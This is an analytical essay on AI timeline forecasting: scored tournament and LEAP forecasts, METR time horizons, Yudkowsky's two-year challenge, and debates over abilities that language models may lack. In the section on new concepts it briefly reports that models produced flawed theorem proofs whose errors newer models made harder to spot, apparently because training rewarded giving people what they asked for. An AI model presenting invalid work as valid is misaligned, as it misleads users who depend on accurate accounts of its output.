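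This doesn't justify assuming constant acceleration instead, because acceleration can stop. The distance to human level is also unclear. Respondents who described their field as machine learning or deep learning as a whole gave answers implying that human level was 32 years away, while answers from those who named a narrower field implied 44, although the whole can hardly reach human level before its parts. Hanson's poll was a reasonable way to collect impressions, but the estimate of a century came from assuming constant speed.

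### Forecasts that we can now score

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, along with short-range questions to check their accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are known. Four of these concern AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

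| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who underestimated that would have been wrong about all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes are independent. The table is therefore stronger evidence that these forecasters expected slow progress in language models than that they are bad at forecasting AI in general.

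The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI, but the questions on climate technology suggest that this wasn't necessarily because they knew more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

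Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### The Millennium problems

In 2025 LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median chances by 2030 of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. A separate question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a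 journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Spreading the experts' 20% probability evenly over the years to 2030 gives about a 4% chance that the first such proof would come within about thirteen months of the survey.

LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so the question for 2027 will resolve as "no". Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview and a member of the LEAP team, had noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. For panellists who also knew the rule, a "yes" for 2030 required a proof by the end of 2028. Their 20% forecast then implies about a 7% chance of a proof in those first thirteen months, so the result is still a surprise.

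Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, mostly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland wondered how far to trust someone with an interest in the answer. A competitor, OpenAI, published a solution about twenty months later, so dismissing the forecast as company publicity would have been a mistake in this case.

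### Time horizons

For longer tasks, forecasters often use the time horizon, a measure devised by the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR gives mostly software tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes the people. A model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, but the model doesn't necessarily work for ten hours itself.

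In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

LEAP asked about a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

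The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' two medians imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours by the middle of 2030 means doubling only about every three years. A few experts may have had good reasons to expect this, and the two medians need not come from the same person. But extending the experts' 2026 forecast at the same rate would have given eight hours in the second half of 2027.

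The November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so it doesn't show that any model has passed eight hours at 80%. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May, it reached eight hours in early October 2026. If it doubles only once a year, it will reach eight hours in about September 2027. The 2030 forecast would be right only if progress slowed a great deal.

Time horizons are measured on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a long one does not establish that a model is competent at other kinds of task. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far, these results give someone who doubts that current methods will produce good judgement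 little reason to change their mind.

### What about AGI itself?

Experts in the same LEAP survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AGI counts as having arrived only if more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050.

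The experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though people will probably quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. That date is conditional, and the experts gave the condition an 80% chance. Half of that is 40%, and the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also gave a quarter of the 80%, or about 20%, to dates up to 2039. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions.

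It is too early to score these forecasts, but some people have already switched to much shorter timelines. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among them, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.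 The new forecasts may turn out to be right, but the public evidence for so large a change is thin.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some expert forecasts look too high. LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. That is about 0.5% of American ride-hailing trips, based on LEAP's estimate of 13.6 million a day. Reaching 7.3% would take about seven million rides a week, and Waymo's competitors would have to grow very fast to close the gap. Mayland forecast 2.2%, because he expected regulation and city-by-city expansion to slow growth.

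Company leaders have also expected AI in general to advance faster than it has. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025. It had not clearly done so by then.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and software, but they overestimated how quickly cars, hydrogen and carbon capture would advance. Progress in those last three areas depends on factories, permits and physical equipment, which language models don't need in order to improve at mathematics.

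### What do these errors justify?

There is a decent case for correcting forecasts about checkable tasks towards faster progress. Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the 2021 contest on MATH, made his own forecasts for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were near the middle, while the contest's forecasters were too low again. His forecasts show that the errors were avoidable, though one good year doesn't prove that he had found the right correction.

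How much to correct forecasts depends on how many independent errors the forecasters have made. Suppose they gave an event a 10% chance, and we start out thinking it equally likely that they are well calibrated or that they are biased and the real chance was 60%. If the event happens, the probability of bias rises to 86%. After four independent surprises of this kind it would be 99.9%, but the tournament's four were closely related and should count for much less. The later surprises are more informative, because forecasters in 2025 and 2026 had already seen the earlier ones and could have adjusted.

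Wider ranges have even better support, because they don't require us to know which way the next error will go. In LEAP's first three surveys, 49% of the variance in forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Someone who adopts a typical expert's range leaves out about half of the variance. Including the disagreement makes the range roughly 1.4 times as wide, which would make both sufficiency and insufficiency claims at 95% harder to defend.

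It is much less clear how to correct forecasts for 2050. In the tournament, people who made accurate short-range forecasts did not differ consistently from other participants in their views about threats to humanity by 2100. So we can't just adopt the long-range opinions of whoever forecast benchmark scores most accurately. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell as events lay further ahead. It also notes that the study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had very little data on such forecasts.

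A surprising benchmark result should also affect some sceptics more than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks too. It notes that someone can expect rapid gains and still think AGI is decades away if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades on roughly these grounds. He can therefore accept every score in the tournament without changing his mind, whereas a sceptic whose doubts rested on slow progress in mathematics should now be much less confident.

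None of the AI questions scored here restricted the methods a system could use, so the errors were about dates, not about whether existing methods were enough.

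## Must a confident long-range sceptic be able to say what AI cannot do in two years?

Surveys usually ask experts when AI will be able to do something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, instead asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. In his October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he recounts the exchange and concludes from their hesitation that people who confidently call AGI distant have not thought it through.

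The essay is mainly about when to start work on AI safety. Its title comes from a 1968 experiment in which students completed questionnaires while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups stay put because they fear looking silly, and that a fire alarm works by making it acceptable to leave. Grace (2021) notes that the psychologists who ran the experiment leaned towards a different explanation, that people fail to see a danger when those around them look relaxed. Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will work as an alarm for AI, so nobody should put off safety work until one comes.

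### Three reasons for calling AGI distant

Yudkowsky says heads of AI laboratories and similar people typically give three reasons in popular articles, though he quotes none of the articles.

Sceptics do not know how to build AGI with present technology. Yudkowsky answers that not knowing how feels the same whether AGI is fifty years away or two. He argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and that to everyone else AGI looks further off than it is. To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, and he doubts that anyone will know this before AGI is built.

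One reader compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The player should expect to need twenty more rolls before every roll, including the one that succeeds. Similarly, if AGI needs an insight that has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a person who says "about twenty years" every year is right about the average wait, but the forecast doesn't get shorter as the insight approaches. The chance of the insight arriving within ten years is still 40%, so a long average wait does not justify confidence about the next decade. To be 95% sure that it won't arrive in ten years, one would need to know that the yearly chance is no more than about 0.5%.

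Researchers find their present work very hard, and suspect that the public thinks it is easy. Yudkowsky replies that tools improve so fast that one computer science graduate can do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He bases the five-year figure on replies on Twitter and his own impression. People at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them well to do easy things. This is a good reason to ignore how hard the work feels when estimating when AGI will arrive. But it doesn't show that AGI is near, because it is about things that were already possible becoming easy, and AGI was not yet possible.

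Finally, sceptics see every day how stupid AI systems are and how little common sense they have. Yudkowsky replies that sceptics who won't believe AGI is near until a system seems smart in conversation are waiting for AGI itself. This was too quick. As a later commenter observed, ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and few people call the 2022 version AGI. So a system did seem smart in conversation before AGI, although people disagreed about what that meant, as Yudkowsky had predicted. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a better answer in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*. He thought that statements such as "AI doesn't know what it's talking about" were trivial if they were about the present and "undefended" if they were about the next thirty years.

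### The question and two answers

Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, while two members kept quiet. The panel fell silent when Yudkowsky asked his question. Eventually two people replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase. The best recent result on these was between 50% and 60%, and the panellist said that "in the next two years, we will not get 80, 90% on that", whatever techniques people used.

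The essay does not name the conference, but it was probably the one that Conn (2017) describes in *Beneficial AI 2017*. Yudkowsky attended, and Demis Hassabis, whom the essay mentions as present, was on a panel that discussed human-level AI on 7 January. If that was the conference, the two years ended in January 2019.

### Winograd schemas

Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The original example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A program gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. People usually score between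 92% and 96%.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, trace the scores:

| Date | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 similar pronoun problems, in a contest |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Standard set of 273 sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | WNLI, a set that uses unpublished schemas |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Standard set |

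The forecast held comfortably at two years, but it would have failed on WNLI with a deadline five months later, and on the standard set too with a deadline ten months later. For deadlines between those two, the result depended on which set the panellist meant, because one 2019 system scored 89% on WNLI and 75.1% on the standard set.

Yudkowsky suspected in October 2017 that the panellist was getting nervous, because a paper from soon after the conference had reported a score of 70%. This was probably the 70% result that Kocijan and colleagues list for 2017, on a modified version of the test. They warn that such versions are usually hand-picked subsets and that their scores may not carry over. Another system from that year scored 52.8% on the standard set.

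The panellist took a bigger risk than someone who makes an insufficiency claim, because "regardless of the techniques" covers techniques that nobody had yet invented. The programs that eventually passed 80% were large language models built on the transformer, which Google published about five months after the January conference. The later scores therefore don't show that the methods of January 2017 would have been enough. The program that scored 90.1% had trained on thousands of similar problems, but such training wasn't necessary to pass 80%, since GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without it.

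### The dishwasher

The dishwasher forecast is harder to score, because the panellist didn't say whose dishes the robot had to handle or how often it had to succeed. A robot that put away one familiar set of plates in a laboratory would fit the wording, but doing it in any kitchen, every night, would be a much greater achievement.

By 2026 robots were doing some related tasks. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, had learned to tidy up and load a dishwasher (Jin, *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку и выполнять другие дела*, 2026). In October a company said that its robot could load washing machines, fold towels and chop vegetables (ABC News, *Meet Taku*, 2026), and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that was betting on humanoids to clean homes. But household robots were still at an early stage: start-ups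 were only beginning to test humanoids in homes in August, and experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expected wider adoption to take years. In December, folding a single towel was still news (DeGeurin, *Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026).

Emptying a dishwasher is also a different job from loading one, because it requires knowing where everything goes. These reports don't show when a robot first emptied one, so it remains unclear whether the forecast was right on the weak reading. On the demanding reading, the forecast almost certainly held in January 2019.

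Both panellists therefore did reasonably well, though this is only weak evidence of their skill. Suppose a careful forecaster gets such forecasts right 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. If we initially think a panellist is equally likely to be either, one correct forecast raises the probability that they are careful only from 50% to 58%.

### Why a sceptic might have no answer

Yudkowsky argues that people who can tell what will be impossible after ten more years of research should already have weaker predictions about the next two years. He concludes that "the two-year problem is hard and the ten-year problem is laughably hard".

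In one sense every such sceptic can name something, because anyone who is 95% sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years must be at least as sure that it won't arrive within two. But if a panellist had answered "AGI", the answer would have been correct and useless. Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive feat, which means finding the boundary between what they could safely rule out and what they could not. Confidence about a distant goal does not always require knowing that boundary, just as an athletics coach can be certain that a pupil won't clear five metres in the high jump without knowing the lowest bar the pupil will fail at.

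A sceptic might not be able to rule out any single modest feat within two years. Suppose AGI needs twenty separate abilities, each with a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 70% chance within ten. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all twenty in ten years is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%. The sceptic can then be nearly certain that AGI won't arrive within ten years, but only 80% confident that any particular ability won't arrive within two, which is too low to count as "very confident".

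The weak point of this defence is its assumption that the abilities are independent. Language models became better at translation, programming and answering exam questions together, because the same training improved all of them. If one advance would bring all twenty abilities at once, the chance of AGI within ten years is 70%, which is too high for the sceptic to be confident. If the abilities are independent, the sceptic can give a fairly modest answer by naming two of them, because the chance that AI will gain any particular pair within two years is only 4%.

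People found it just as hard to say what AI would be unable to do when the question came up again in *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* (2022). One reader was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would not play an unfamiliar board game, as complex as chess, as well as an average human beginner, but added that it would probably fail at less impressive things too. In *gpt-4 prediction*, a blogger was tempted to name Morse code, which no earlier GPT model could read, but hesitated. Abilities emerge in an order that has little to do with how hard they seem to people. GPT-3, for instance, needed to be larger to do simple arithmetic than to translate well between many languages. The same blogger did predict that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, which was wrong by most people's standards.

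### Was the question fair?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models*, agreed with most of the essay but thought that Yudkowsky had treated the panel unfairly. He argued that even someone with a perfect model of AI progress, who could calculate that a robot had a 3.74% chance of managing the dishes, would have to search through many feats to find the least impressive one that qualified. They would also have to decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%, and who had to find the feat impressive. Hassabis was in the room and might set his company to work on whatever they named, making it more likely to happen. A panellist would look foolish if wrong and gain very little if right. Mowshowitz took the silence to mean that people were thinking, as one would hope.

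This explanation of the silence is convincing, and it leaves the panel's earlier confidence without much support, as Mowshowitz accepts. He suspects that Yudkowsky is mostly right about the motives, because an expert who says AGI is near and turns out wrong looks silly, whereas saying "decades" is safe. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that surveys ask researchers what they are confident AI will not achieve in the next *N* years. That would remove most of the unfairness, since people could think in private before answering.

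### What could check the distant claim?

Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that long-range views need not rest on short-range ones. Someone might believe that AGI needs a different kind of thinking from anything machine learning produces, that progress will slow down, or that civilisation will collapse first. None of these beliefs implies much about the next two years. A sceptic who holds one of them can see a program win at Go and reasonably conclude that Go was easier than it looked.

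A commenter compared long-range scepticism about AI to climate science, which predicts long-term trends without being able to predict the weather. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that long-range confidence always requires two-year predictions. But climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures and well-understood physics. Similarly, an engineer can be confident that a million people won't live on Mars in ten years, without being able to name the least impressive space mission that won't happen in the next two, because the engineer can estimate how many launches a city would need. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of what AGI needs.

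So the best case for Yudkowsky is that without a model that predicts some nearer event, nobody can check the sceptic's distant claim before the date arrives, though it may be right. Another of Mowshowitz's readers came close to this argument, complaining that a view of AGI that stays the same whatever AI achieves is unfalsifiable. The reader added that it is inconsistent to count AI's failures as evidence that AGI is distant while ignoring its successes. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that AGI is more than ten years off, and thinks AI has an even chance of passing some test this year. If failure would raise the 90% to 94%, success must lower it to 86%, because the two must average 90%.

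A sceptic can consistently ignore both outcomes of a test, but then the test does not check their view. The Winograd schemas ended up much like this. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, had hoped that only a program with common sense could pass it. By 2022 they had concluded that programs could pass without common sense, partly because word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. The warning was sensible, and a sceptic who had given it in advance could fairly discount the later scores, but one who thought of it only after the programs passed would have a weaker case for doing so.

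A good two-year forecast is useful only if it follows from the sceptic's reason for thinking AGI is distant. Someone who thinks neural networks cannot acquire common sense should be able to name a task that requires it and that the networks will still fail at in two years. Someone whose doubts are about robots need not be swayed by high scores on language tests, but should expect robots to still have trouble loading a dishwasher. Likewise, someone confident that AGI will arrive within ten years should be able to name something impressive that AI will probably do within two.

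### Did the essay deny anyone the right to long timelines?

After Constantin replied to Yudkowsky's essay, readers disagreed about what the essay had claimed. One thought she was responding to a "vibe that you have no right to think there are long timelines", and took Yudkowsky to require many concrete predictions from anyone who is confident that strong AI is more than a few years away. This reader didn't know enough about current machine learning to make useful short-term predictions, but thought this would make long-term predictions worse, not meaningless. Another thought the essay claimed only that we should distrust anyone who says AGI will almost certainly take centuries but can't support this with estimates for more specific goals.

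The narrower reading fits the text better. Yudkowsky grants that "AGI is 50 years away" may happen to be true, and he says that nobody, himself included, can predict the details of the future. He objects to narrow ranges and confident denials. But he also wrote that predictions of what AI cannot do in two years should be "queued up and ready to go", which asks for more than his argument supports. Some readers understandably felt that he was telling them what they were allowed to believe.

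## Do language models lack something that known methods cannot add?

Yudkowsky's panel struggled to name anything AI would fail at, but several recent sceptics have named abilities they think language models lack. They usually mention continual learning (learning after training ends), learning from less data, forming new concepts, or planning with a model of the world. For this to count against existing methods, the sceptics have to show both that language models lack the ability and that no known method could add it.

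### Whose claim covers what?

Most of the best-known sceptics argue only that language models lack something, not that known methods cannot add it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said we won't get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". In 2022 he proposed a set of neural networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use the predictions to plan. If that worked without a further basic idea, it would be a success for an existing method.

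Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to learning by imitation. He argued in a 2025 interview that language models learn what a person would say, not what happens in the world when someone acts, and that an AI should keep learning from its own experience. His criticism is aimed at language models, and the alternative he proposes builds on reinforcement learning, an existing method. Gary Marcus argued in 2022 against relying on deep learning alone and in favour of hybrids with symbolic methods. A hybrid of two known approaches is a combination in the sense used here, so Marcus's position still allows existing methods a large role.

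Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, comes closest to ruling out all known methods, expecting that "none of the currently known avenues" will lead to AGI. The avenues it discusses all extend language models, through larger models, reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and software for agents. In a reply to a reader, Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that someone could build a self-improving AI out of language models after all. The overall view is much more moderate than the opening claim suggests, and easier to defend, because the essay also says that few ideas are missing, that they may take 5 to 15 years to find, and that "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" might be enough.

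### Learning after training

A language model's weights normally stop changing when its developers finish training it. After that, the model can use whatever is in its context window (the text it can read at one time), including its own notes. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that notes are no substitute for the way a person changes over twenty years in a career.

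Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict another program's moves while that program learns to play Breakout by adjusting its weights over millions of steps. We then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the imitation. Byrnes thinks the transformer may copy a player of a given skill level very well, but that it can't reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights while its own stay fixed.

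Byrnes also proposes testing a model by removing everything related to linear algebra from its training data, putting textbooks on the subject in its context window, and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model will fail, because eigenvectors can't be understood without understanding matrices, and the model would have to make sense of it all in a single pass through its layers before writing each token. He argues that writing notes won't help, because on the next pass the model will understand them no better than the textbook.

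One reader replied that writing removes the limit on how many steps of reasoning can build on each other. The model can work out one idea, write an explanation that suits it and start the next pass from there, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful explanations. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about written steps supports this reply in principle. Byrnes accepts that a model could imitate a computer this way, but not that it would realistically come to understand a new subject. So they disagree about what training will produce, and Byrnes's experiment could help settle that. He says nobody has run it, and it would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text.

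Even if Byrnes is right, his argument covers only models with frozen weights. He also believes developers can't turn the later stages of language-model training into real continual learning, but says arguing for this is outside the scope of his post. He expects somebody to invent a proper continual learner, and thinks it will be code that updates weights by gradient descent, which people have used for decades, or something similar. One obvious combination of existing methods is a model that learns something from its context, writes training examples about it and trains on them. Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones this way, and it is unclear whether fixing that needs a new basic idea or just a lot of engineering.

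People disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". Outsiders can't give Amodei's claim much weight without seeing that evidence. The newsletter Interconnects treats continual learning as a matter of giving models the right information at the right time, and predicts a good version around 2027. That could produce an assistant that remembers how its user likes to work, but Byrnes is asking for a system that could found a new field of mathematics.

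### How much data does it take?

AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top rank. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that this is at least a thousand times what a professional could play in a lifetime.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who are both concerned about the dangers of AI, held a written debate called *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski had once thought that transformers needed far more data than people because they couldn't represent human concepts. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much text as a person learns from. Entrants matched GPT-2 by adjusting the models' design and going over the text more times. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered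 that the entrants had small budgets, and that his old view would have ruled out reaching even GPT-2's level with so little text. The result shows that known methods can be made to use data much more efficiently, but not that they can match people.

When a system can generate its own practice, inefficient learning mainly makes training more expensive. AlphaStar completed its 60,000 years of practice in weeks. Inefficiency is a more serious obstacle when experience is slow or rare, as in running a company or treating an unusual disease. So a sceptic whose argument relies on inefficiency should say which tasks can't supply enough data.

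### New concepts

Benson-Tilsen's main doubt is about language models' creativity. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas language models take their concepts from text by people who have already done that work. He adds that a model can't easily learn how to discover things by copying, because mathematicians seldom publish their false starts or the small judgements that led them to drop an idea.

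Demski thinks language models are already slightly creative. He cites an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model had only attached a new label to something it already understood. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Both concerns are reasonable, and neither side can refute the other without an agreed test for creativity.

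In 2025, Demski found that when he asked language models to prove new theorems, the proofs usually contained a basic error, which newer models only made harder to spot. He suspected that training had taught the models to give people what they asked for even without a valid proof. Sixteen months later, in 2026, AI was producing major computer-checked proofs, so the errors were not a permanent limit. But those proofs answered questions that people had already posed, so they don't settle whether language models lack something that known methods cannot add. There has been no comparable progress in developing new concepts. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

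### Planning with a model of the world

A system that can predict what its actions will do can compare plans before choosing one. AlphaGo could look ahead reliably because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does. Nobody can write down such rules for running a shop, so a system that runs one has to learn what its actions will do.

One reader of the debate thought Benson-Tilsen should have emphasized this more. In 2025 Claude made terrible decisions when it ran a vending-machine business, and language models were struggling with Pokémon, a game for children. The reader said they would change their mind and give short timelines a probability of at least 75% if models could handle realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours meets that condition if the tasks it is based on are realistic enough.

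Ruthenis also argued that language models lose track of a task once it becomes more complicated than the patterns they have memorised. *A Bear Case* claims that if the models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the simplest AutoGPT set-up of early 2023 would have brought it out. That claim was mistaken, since much the same loop works well with later models.

The doubt is more persuasive for messy work. Wiblin, who reviewed the year's evidence for 80,000 Hours, describes a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. If language models do lack an adequate model of the world, we should expect that lack to matter most in messy work.

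### Can developers keep fixing the gaps?

At the start of the debate, Demski gave a 50 to 60% probability that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by about 2030. His main reason was that AI companies change their training methods when the old ones stop producing improvements. Training on text alone limits a model to what people can write. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and rewarding answers that a program has verified raises it to whatever we can test, which may be far above human level. He counted two such changes, in 2022 and 2024, and expected one or two more before AI began to speed up the research.

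Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole, because fixing one weakness only reveals the next. Demski replied that developers can try again as often as they like. This is a good answer if the weaknesses are small and separate, but not if fixing one of them requires an idea nobody has had.

Demski doesn't claim that existing methods are enough. If the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger, he would give superhuman AI no more than a 10% chance. By the end of the debate his overall estimate had dropped to about 30%, so at least two thirds of it depended on something besides scale. He also says that his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last, with a median of decades after some conversations and less than ten years after others, so none of his figures is very reliable.

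His other argument is that even an uncreative model could greatly speed up research if it could find all the published ideas about AI, combine them and write the code. A design that would take a professor's students thirty years to build might take a few weeks. Researchers could then test far more of the untried combinations, and a failure to find one that works would be much stronger evidence than it is now that none does. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* lists this as a separate possibility, in which language models never become AGI by themselves but can still automate enough AI research to matter.

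Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks forecasters can extrapolate from current trends whether or not an ingredient is missing. His case rests partly on the short waits implied by Lindy's law. He also argues that AI companies won't risk a new approach while larger models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped.

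### The same mistake in the other direction

Benson-Tilsen complains that people who are confident of AGI soon never state the premise that matters most. He reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. AI can do many tasks that it couldn't do before.
2. It may still do badly at truly novel ones.
3. Current research will soon produce AI that does well at those too.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two without a further premise, perhaps that no important ingredient is missing, or that AI companies will find whatever is missing within a few years. He says he has repeatedly asked people to state this premise and has rarely got an answer.

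He compares the trend in AI to carriages drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight. That trend doesn't mean horses will eventually pull a skyscraper, and vehicles kept getting more powerful only because people invented engines. He thinks language models improved so quickly because they absorbed an enormous stock of human writing, which can happen only once. He also says that when a model does something impressive, we should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than we had thought.

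The criticism is sound, and sceptics make the reverse mistake. Those who infer from past failures that no combination will work are making a claim about systems nobody has tested, as are optimists who infer from past successes that nothing is missing. Alexander's argument also assumes that nothing is missing, because the existing proposals will rescue progress only if one of them works. If none does, the wait could be long, since neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1990s and 2000s.

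The optimists have some evidence. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from training models with rewards for answers that pass a check, and this source doesn't run out as human writing does. This weakens the argument that a single exhausted source explains the trend, though only for tasks with good checks.

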